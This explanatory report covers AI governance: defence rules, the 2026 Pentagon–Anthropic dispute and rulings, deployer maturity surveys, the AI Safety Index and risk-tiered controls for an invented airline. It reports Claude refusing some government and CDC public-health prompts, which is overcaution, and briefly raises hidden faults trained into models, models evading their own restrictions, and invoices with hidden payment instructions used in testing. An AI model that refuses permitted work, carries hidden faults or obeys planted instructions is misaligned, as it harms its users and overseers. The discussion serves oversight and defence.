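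There is little published evidence that suppliers extend government requirements to their private customers. Some controls should spread easily. A supplier that writes down a model's known faults for one agency can give the same document to an airline at almost no cost, and if the agency finds a fault in a shared model, the supplier may fix it for everyone. Other requirements, such as a ban on training with the agency's data or a process for appealing its decisions, protect only the agency and the people it makes decisions about. A supplier can also sell governments a separate product, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models for national security users.

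### Defence rules before 2026

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, such as those that control weapons or support intelligence work, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The Pentagon has its own rules. In February 2020 it adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means the system has a defined use and has passed tests for it. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

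The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

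The UK's Ministry of Defence issued comparable rules for all its AI in November 2024, in a directive called JSP 936. Teams have to assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life, and riskier systems need approval from someone more senior. As in the US, the rules apply first to the ministry's own staff, but suppliers have to provide evidence such as test results and an account of how the system can fail.

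A military can be eager to use AI and still accept all of these rules. A weapon that hits the wrong target wastes ammunition and can kill the army's own soldiers, so the military itself bears some of the loss when AI is unreliable. Its interest in preventing harm to others is less certain. Civilians near a target, or people whose messages an agency collects, aren't customers and can rarely sue the supplier. Their protection depends mostly on the law and on the military's own rules.

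### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute, and most of the facts are uncontested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to US$200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

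In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

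On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), issued an AI strategy that requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement followed a disagreement with one supplier but applies to all of them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

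The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The company received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

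### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March and has so far won one and lost the other.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
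| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that the designation exceeded Hegseth's powers under the statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to models it had already delivered,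 and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

Anthropic won only part of its case, as Lin rejected its separation-of-powers claim and ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

A week after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported on 3 September. His statement was consistent with the ruling, because Lin had struck down only the designation under the first statute and the designation under the other was still in force.

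The appeals court in Washington then upheld the designation in September, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges had already signalled some deference in April. According to MeriTalk, they weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

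The judges' reasons differed from Lin's partly because the second statute is worded differently. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), that statute covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" software, which the court held doesn't require malice. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply changed versions. It also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. On free speech, it concluded that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed, not because of what Anthropic said. The law firm, which advises businesses that the ruling exposes to risk, criticises much of this reasoning.

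The courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery, but it could train a hidden fault into the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before use, which would probably catch common faults. A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would be very hard to find, as rare failures are in any audit. Every developer that sells the Pentagon a model poses this risk.

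On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court decides, contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to report where they use Claude in government work, and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to.

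### Who should decide what the military does with AI

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a use of AI, and courts can stop an unlawful one, but Anthropic writes its own terms of service. If ten suppliers each kept their own list of forbidden uses, a military unit's options would depend on which supplier's model its software used, and could change when that supplier replaced its chief executive.

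Michael stated in court papers that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even if exceptions were rarely needed, a commander with minutes to stop a missile couldn't wait for a supplier to approve one.

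Restrictions can also pass from one company to the next. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview on 20 November in which Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what many of the Pentagon's contractors do. His description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record, but his point is reasonable, because a weapons maker that builds its software on Claude takes on Anthropic's terms, and the Pentagon may too when it buys the weapon.

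Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. No general law stops a hospital from asking an ordinary chatbot whether a patient is having a heart attack, but the developer may know that the chatbot gets the answer wrong too often. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and did not question the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

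Anthropic's case on surveillance is different. If the law allows an agency to collect certain records, and the public has been protected mainly because nobody has time to read them all, a model that can read every record removes that protection without any change in the law. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should deal with this, and that a company's values are a poor substitute for a vote. Anthropic can reply that Congress may take years, and that no supplier has to help in the meantime.

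Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. A contract that allowed any lawful use would then cover whatever the new policy permitted. Anthropic's restriction would have survived such a change, which is why the company valued it and the Pentagon objected to it.

Each side's main argument supports its own freedom to end the relationship. The Pentagon may refuse to buy a model with restrictions, as Lin accepted, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move its work to another supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute instead. The litigation is therefore about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. No court in either case has had to decide whether the Defense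 Production Act could have forced Anthropic to sell, because the Pentagon didn't carry out its threat to use the Act.

The punishment may matter more to other suppliers than the argument. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, well above the US$200 million agreement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Suppose a supplier would earn US$20 million from a defence contract, and a designation would cost it another US$500 million in profit. If refusing the Pentagon's terms meant losing the contract and facing a 10 per cent chance of designation, refusal would cost US$70 million on average, including US$50 million from the risk of designation.

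Refusing a buyer's terms is also expensive because competitors can take the work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", but he was hardly a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the work. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

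### Reliable systems and restricted uses

The Pentagon wanted a model that worked, that nobody could tamper with and that its own staff had tested. It objected to a supplier deciding what the model could be used for, but not to safety controls in general, so the dispute doesn't prove that military buyers weaken AI safety.

| Control | What it does | Position in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of each new model | Finds errors and security faults before use | The Pentagon and cloud companies do this themselves |
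| No access for the developer after delivery | Prevents tampering during an operation | The Pentagon wanted this, and the court found that Claude already met it |
| Real-time blocking of harmful activity | Stops misuse by the model's users | Anthropic has it in its commercial models but not in Claude Gov |
| Ban on the two uses | Keeps the model out of work that Anthropic considers unsafe | The Pentagon rejected it |

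The third row shows that a defence customer can have fewer of the developer's safeguards than a private one, even when it has no dispute with the developer. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This may be sensible for a military with its own security staff, because a supplier that could watch and block its work would be a security risk. But it makes the Pentagon responsible for misuse by its own people.

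A control that protects the public by refusing to give dangerous answers can also make a system less reliable for disease specialists and stop them from doing their jobs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for public health work.

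The government does not always want fewer restrictions. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, arguing that the models could get around their own security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later after agreeing safeguards with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. At the time, the administration was also defending in court its decision to blacklist Anthropic over restrictions it considered excessive.

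Testing could settle some disagreements between a supplier and a military buyer about how a model may be used. If Anthropic's only objection to autonomous weapons were that Claude makes too many mistakes, they could agree on a maximum error rate in realistic trials, and the restriction could end once a model met it. The limit might have to be very low, because even a 1 per cent error rate would mean about ten wrong decisions in 1,000 attacks. Testing can't settle the disagreement about surveillance, because a more accurate model would make fewer false accusations but would also be better at watching everyone, which Anthropic's restriction was meant to prevent.

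## Why some companies lead and others lag

Two companies can face the same laws, insurers and customers and still control AI very differently. The reason matters because a company that can't afford a testing team needs different help from one where nobody is in charge of AI risk.

### How McKinsey scores deployers

For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. It used their answers to score how complete each organisation's controls were across strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and AI agents.

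Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which publishes more results from the same survey, explains the four levels. An organisation at level 1 has developed basic practices. At level 2 it is bringing them into its work, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme to look for problems in advance. For example, an airline at level 1 might have a written rule that staff check its chatbot's refund answers, while at level 3 staff would be doing those checks.

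The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier round, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and had no separate dimension for agents. Adding that dimension is unlikely to explain the rise, because agent controls were among the weakest areas, but a different mix of respondents might. The scores also seem sensitive to how analysts process the answers. For the earlier round, McKinsey put the United States at 2.4, while Stanford HAI put North America as a whole at 2.1, a difference as large as the year's rise in the average.

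Only about 30 per cent of organisations reached level 3 or above in strategy, governance or agent controls. The rest reported lacking some of the practices McKinsey considers necessary. Technology, media and telecoms companies scored highest, along with financial services. Asia-Pacific averaged 2.5 and North America 2.2, but the survey had no respondents from China.

Organisations were also more likely to recognise some risks than to act on them. Stanford HAI reports that 74 per cent considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 71 per cent were working to reduce it. For unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44 and 29 per cent.

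### Size and fixed costs

Large companies can spread the cost of a testing team over many AI systems. The spending plans in Stanford HAI's report fit this explanation. Eighty per cent of organisations with revenue below US$1 billion expected to spend less than US$5 million on responsible AI, which includes specialist staff, technical systems and legal advice. Among those with revenue of at least US$30 billion, 41 per cent expected to spend US$25 million or more. But large companies also have more AI to control. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 54 per cent of respondents at companies with revenue of at least US$1 billion were scaling AI across the business, compared with a third at smaller companies.

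Company size explains only part of the difference. In McKinsey's earlier trust survey, companies with revenue above US$10 billion were about as likely to be in the lowest spending group as in the highest. In the later survey, 18 per cent of the US$30 billion group expected to spend less than US$5 million. These companies could easily afford a testing team. Some may use AI only for harmless tasks, but others probably lag for reasons unrelated to cost.

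### Supervision of banks

Banks had a head start because US regulators issued guidance in April 2011 on managing the risk from mathematical models, such as those that score loan applicants. The regulators expected banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff test them and monitor the results. A bank that already employs these testers can ask them to test a chatbot.

McKinsey attributes the lead of financial and technology companies partly to stronger risk management, as this explanation predicts. But the lead was small in the earlier survey. Financial and professional services scored 2.1, against an average of 2.0, and technology, media and telecoms companies also scored 2.1 without comparable supervision. Grouping banks with law firms and consultants may have hidden a larger effect among banks. Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery* reports that 41 per cent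 of financial companies reached level 3 in agent controls, second only to the technology group. That figure deserves little weight because Oriserve is a vendor and McKinsey's article doesn't state it.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC (which supervises national banks) and a third regulator replaced the 2011 guidance for banks with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC said the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a customer chatbot built on a language model.

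The new guidance is also looser. According to PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026), it is most relevant to banks with more than US$30 billion in assets, and banks should rely on their general risk management for generative AI. KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors will criticise a bank only when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, not merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, but according to an opinion article in American Banker, bankers have to work out agent controls themselves for now. Banks may keep their lead because they have the staff and habits, but they no longer have model-risk guidance to follow for the newest systems.

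### Exposure to customers

A company whose customers see its AI make mistakes has more reason to prevent them. This could help explain why banks and telecoms companies, which serve millions of people directly, score well. But retailers and airlines also serve millions directly, and neither is among the leading sectors. Professional firms shared the top score in the earlier survey, although many of them serve mainly other businesses.

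Comparing systems within one company would test the effect of customers better than comparing industries, which differ in many other respects. If customers matter most, an airline would check its refund chatbot more thoroughly than the software it uses to rank job applicants, even though a wrongly rejected applicant may lose much more than a misinformed passenger.

### A clear owner for AI risk

McKinsey found that organisations with a dedicated AI governance role, or internal audit and ethics staff, in charge of AI risk averaged 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8.

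The 0.8-point gap probably overstates the effect of ownership. According to Stanford HAI, only 5 per cent of organisations, about 25 of the 500, had no responsible function. The 2.6 is the average for the best-scoring kinds of owner, which about 22 per cent of organisations had. The remaining organisations mostly left the job to security, compliance or data teams, and they must have averaged about 2.2 for the overall average to be 2.3. Having an ordinary owner instead of none is therefore associated with a difference of only about half the gap.

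Some of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated, because governance is one of its five dimensions. If all five count equally, a company that rose from level 1 to level 3 in governance by appointing an owner would gain 0.4 points without doing any more testing or monitoring. Concern about AI risk may also lead a company both to appoint an owner and to buy controls, in which case appointing an owner at a careless company might achieve little.

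Even so, ownership probably helps. In the earlier example, a manager who bore the full cost of controls but only a quarter of the company's loss bought none. An owner accountable for the full cost and the full loss would make a better choice, if they have the authority to delay a launch.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations overlap, since a large bank with many customers is also likely to have a chief AI risk officer. Another survey of maturity scores wouldn't separate them. Researchers would have to find cases where one cause changes while the others stay much the same, and have outsiders check each company's controls.

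| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Small companies improve when controls become cheaper | Offer free shared testing to a random half of a group of small companies |
| Supervision | Banks neglect AI that the new guidance leaves out | Compare controls on chatbots and credit models at the same banks before and after April 2026 |
| Customers | Companies control visible systems best | Compare a company's customer chatbot with its recruitment software, allowing for the harm each could do |
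| Clear owner | Controls improve after the appointment | Record the dates of appointments and new controls over several years |

The banking test can be run now, but banks are still building their first controls on chatbots, which would hide some of the effect of removing the guidance. Comparing banks with insurers, which these three regulators don't supervise, would help to allow for that.

### Whether safety spending pays for itself

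If controls raised profits, companies that lag would have a financial reason to catch up. McKinsey reports that organisations investing US$25 million or more in responsible AI are far more likely to see large benefits from AI, including an effect of more than 5 per cent on EBIT (earnings before interest and tax). It concludes that such investment is "not a tax on innovation".

Company size alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that 12 per cent of large companies and 4 per cent of small ones earn a lot from AI, whatever they spend on safety. Suppose also that 40 per cent of large companies and 2 per cent of small ones spend US$25 million on safety. In a group of 100 large and 900 small companies, 9.5 per cent of the high spenders would earn a lot from AI, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. The high spenders would be about twice as likely to earn a lot from AI, even though their safety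 spending had no effect on earnings.

AI earnings could also fund safety spending, the reverse of McKinsey's claim. For a company with EBIT of US$3 billion, 5 per cent is US$150 million, so a company already earning that much from AI can easily afford US$25 million for safety. At a company with EBIT of US$100 million, 5 per cent is only US$5 million, which wouldn't cover that spending. Passing both thresholds therefore doesn't show that the safety spending paid for itself.

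Earlier and heavier use of AI is another possible cause. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. These organisations worked to reduce more AI risks than others. But nearly three-quarters of them had also fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, and they were more than twice as likely to devote over 15 per cent of their technology budget to AI. Tara Balakrishnan, a co-author of the survey, says their advantage "cannot be reduced to budget". That is plausible, but the survey can't show how much of the advantage, if any, comes from managing risk.

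Some controls may well still pay for themselves. In McKinsey's trust survey, 62 per cent of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale. A permission limit that makes a company confident enough to launch a profitable agent can pay for itself without ever stopping an accident. When asked about their responsible AI policies, 36 per cent of respondents reported better business operations and 25 per cent fewer incidents, while 20 per cent saw no significant effect. Nineteen per cent thought the policies had brought products to market faster, and 16 per cent thought they had slowed them down. These are opinions, often from people whose job is to run the policies.

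Even a sound finding that safety pays would apply only up to a certain level of spending. In the worked example, the company's first €1 million of controls reduces its total expected cost by €1 million, and the next €2 million raises it by €1 million. A study comparing companies that spend €1 million with companies that spend nothing would correctly find that controls pay, but the company would gain nothing overall from spending the €3 million that is best for society.

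### A trial that could settle it

A randomised trial could separate the effect of controls from the effects of company size, wealth and experience. Suppose a supplier of customer-service chatbots has 400 business clients willing to take part. It picks 200 at random to receive a named owner, a monthly check of sampled answers and tighter permission limits. The other 200 receive the same package a year later. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar in other respects.

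The researchers would record the full cost of the controls, including staff time and delayed launches. Outside reviewers would then read equal-sized random samples of conversations from both groups without knowing which clients had the controls. If clients counted their own errors instead, those with better monitoring would find more and appear less safe. The study should also estimate customers' losses, because profit alone can't show whether the controls were worthwhile for society. MIT Sloan Management Review found no agreed way to measure the return on responsible AI, so the researchers would need to choose their measures before seeing any results.

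A trial of this size could show whether the controls work. To detect a fall in wrong answers from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, reviewers would need to read about 9,400 conversations from each group, or 47 per client, and somewhat more if errors cluster at particular clients. An effect on profit would be much harder to detect because profit varies for many reasons. If the yearly change in clients' profit margins had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of nearly 3 points or more. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 1,600 companies in each group.

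Nobody is likely to assign US$25 million budgets at random, but a very large company could introduce its controls one division at a time, in random order. Following the same companies over several years would be cheaper, and Tinkoff and colleagues already have 552 respondents who answered in both 2025 and 2026. Comparing each company with its own past removes lasting differences such as its industry. It wouldn't account for changes during the study, such as a new chief executive who expands AI and safety at the same time.

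### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers directly. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents, test results, news reports and companies' answers to its own questionnaire up to 3 June 2026. It organised this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

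Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They could weight the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The December scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade | Answered the 2026 questionnaire |
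|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

Anthropic led in five domains and OpenAI in risk assessment. No company scored above D+ on existential safety. Small differences in grade mean little, since OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing only 0.03 points. The gap of more than two points between the top and bottom companies is much more likely to reflect a real difference.

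### Objections to the grades

The index may partly reward openness. The five developers that answered the questionnaire took the top five places, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh the first time it didn't respond. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers provide evidence for others. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies tell it.

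Openness doesn't explain the whole gap. Without the information-sharing domain, the top four companies keep their order, with Anthropic at about 2.5, and Mistral still scores below 0.3. These scores are approximations from the published letter grades, and information about the other five domains also depends on what companies choose to disclose.

Some indicators reflect contested views about policy, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A developer could reject that proposal and still test its models thoroughly. The grades also depend on the experts' judgement because they can choose the weights. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

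eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. They don't measure spending either, and the institute can't assess some important investments, such as the security that protects a model from theft. A low score is therefore not proof of under-investment. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies, and a less capable model may need fewer controls.

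It would help if developers reported results on the same safety tests. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers publish results on common tests of ability. But among the models it compared, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one with reported results on more than two of the responsible AI tests it tracked. Developers also run internal tests, but buyers can't easily compare the results.

### What the ratings suggest about the causes

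The explanations for deployers don't fit developers very well. Google, Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic but scored lower. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all offer chatbots to the public, but they came second, fourth and seventh. Even the leading companies don't have fully clear lines of authority. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement, and it urged OpenAI to remove its management's power to overrule its safety advisory group.

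Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the low grades in the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU and the AI Act applies to it. This only weakly counts against his explanation, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine model developers, so the next edition will be a better test.

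Leaders' beliefs may matter more than any of these factors. The institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from advanced AI, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. With just nine companies to compare, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

### Whether laggards catch up

Many controls are easy to copy. A lagging company can read a leader's published safety framework, buy the same filter and ask staff to check a sample of answers. Published methods can help with a lack of knowledge and training, which was the most common obstacle to responsible AI in McKinsey's trust survey, at 59 per cent, ahead of resources and budgets at 48 per cent.

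Deployers seem to be catching up slightly. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations without a responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent in a year. Latin America, the lowest-scoring region in the earlier survey, improved the most, from 1.8 to 2.2. But a policy is easy to copy, and a regional average can rise even if the region's weakest companies don't improve. MIT Sloan Management Review warned that companies that were behind would have to invest aggressively to avoid staying behind, because the use of AI keeps growing. For example, a company that adds controls to 10 systems a year but launches 15 has five more uncontrolled systems each year.

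The gap between leading and lagging developers has grown. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the December edition, already described the top performers as pulling ahead. Among the eight developers graded in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores then rose from 1.69 to 2.19 points. Two new indicators, a new expert on the panel and xAI's silence may explain some of the increase.

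The Future of Life Institute publishes the index to put companies under reputational pressure that counteracts the incentives to neglect safety. Only Meta's score rose between the two editions. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, and its bug bounty programme covered some catastrophic risks. Another developer could adopt both practices fairly quickly, but building an experienced safety team takes longer.

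The gap could also close because the leaders get worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, also fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

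Laggards may have little reason to catch up if buyers can't tell them from leaders, because the leaders' improvements can raise the laggards' profits too. In the earlier market for refund chatbots, a careless supplier earned €30,000 per sale when half of the chatbots were safe. If other suppliers improved until three-quarters were safe, travel agencies would pay up to €90,000 for any chatbot, and the careless supplier's profit per sale would rise to €40,000. An independent audit that showed which chatbots were unsafe would cut that profit to at most €10,000.

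A company that lags on safety can also use the time it saves on testing to launch first, as in the race between two developers. Launching first helps it less when a large client tests the product before buying, because a supplier with weak controls may have to fix the faults before it can sell anything.

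## Matching controls to risk as a middle ground

A lagging company that wants to catch up has to decide which of its AI systems to protect first. It can adopt AI widely and give each use controls in proportion to the harm it could do. To do this, the company sorts its uses into risk tiers. Uses in the same tier get the same controls because their possible harm is similar.

Matching controls to risk is a middle ground between banning AI tools and leaving their use unrestricted. The consulting firm BCG (2023) described some companies that had blocked generative AI tools and others that had let their use grow under loose oversight, and concluded that "neither extreme is the right choice". A ban stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and employees may get round it with tools the company can't monitor. Unrestricted use leaves the most dangerous systems without protection. A company could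 also choose a moderate budget and protect every system equally, but that would ignore the differences in risk between them.

An invented airline illustrates how much those differences matter. Its assistant for drafting internal emails brings a yearly benefit of €200,000 and, without controls, an expected yearly harm to everyone of €10,000. For its chatbot that answers refund questions, the figures are €900,000 and €400,000. For its agent that pays suppliers' invoices, they are €1.5 million and €1.6 million. As in the earlier worked example, spending on controls has diminishing returns. The first €100,000 spent on a use halves its harm, and halving it again takes another €200,000.

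| Policy | Spending on controls | Remaining harm | Benefit minus spending and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all three | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| No controls | €0 | €2.01 million | €0.59 million |
| €133,000 for each use | €0.40 million | €0.86 million | €1.34 million |
| €300,000 for each use | €0.90 million | €0.50 million | €1.20 million |
| Nothing for the assistant, €100,000 for the chatbot, €300,000 for the agent | €0.40 million | €0.61 million | €1.59 million |

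Matching controls to risk prevents €250,000 more harm than an equal split of the same budget. The payment agent gains the most. Without controls it does more harm than good, but with €300,000 of controls it is worth €0.8 million a year.

### Sorting three uses into tiers

An airline won't know the expected harm this precisely, but it can still put each use in a tier by asking who could be harmed, how badly, whether the action can be undone and how soon someone would notice a failure.

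| | Drafting assistant | Refund chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed? | Mainly the employee using it | Passengers | The airline and its suppliers |
| How badly? | A few wasted minutes | Hundreds of euros each | Thousands of euros per payment, and an unpaid small supplier might be unable to pay its staff |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, before the email goes out | Usually, if the airline finds the passenger | Often not, once a fraudster has moved the money |
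| How soon would someone notice? | Within minutes | After weeks, or never | Within a day if someone checks daily |
| Tier | Low | Medium | High |

The worst answers should decide the tier. If the airline averaged all four answers, a system that could cause a fatal injury might end up in the middle tier because everyone would notice the injury at once.

The drafting assistant needs only cheap controls. The airline can approve one tool whose supplier agrees not to train models on the airline's text, tell staff what not to paste into it, and name someone to answer questions. New teams shouldn't need a separate review to start using it. The assistant would move to a higher tier if it began sending emails before anyone had read them, or if managers used it to rank job applicants.

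The refund chatbot can mislead many passengers before anyone complains. A good first control is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the relevant passage on the refund page and the model answers from it. Popchanovska and colleagues note that this method reduces invented answers but depends on how complete and current the documents are. The airline should therefore test the chatbot with known questions whenever the model or the refund policy changes, pass unclear cases to staff, and check a random sample of conversations every month. If staff find an error, they should look for other passengers who received the same answer. The chatbot would belong in a higher tier if it could issue refunds itself or started answering questions such as whether a passenger can safely fly after surgery.

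Permission limits matter most for the payment agent. The airline could let it pay only suppliers whose bank details an employee has confirmed, up to €5,000 per invoice and €50,000 a day, and send larger invoices to an employee for approval. The maximum loss then depends on the daily limit and how quickly staff detect a fault. A faulty agent could misdirect up to €50,000 if staff check the payments every morning, but up to €1 million if they check only once every 20 working days.

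Before launch, testers should send the agent false invoices, including some with hidden instructions to pay a different account. The airline can then start with ten suppliers and add more if the agent makes no serious mistakes. Employees should approve only the few large or unusual payments, because someone who approves 500 invoices a day will soon stop reading them. If the agent could also add new suppliers or pay without a daily limit, it would need a fourth, stricter tier, since a single fault could empty the airline's account.

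### Shorter reviews for harmless uses

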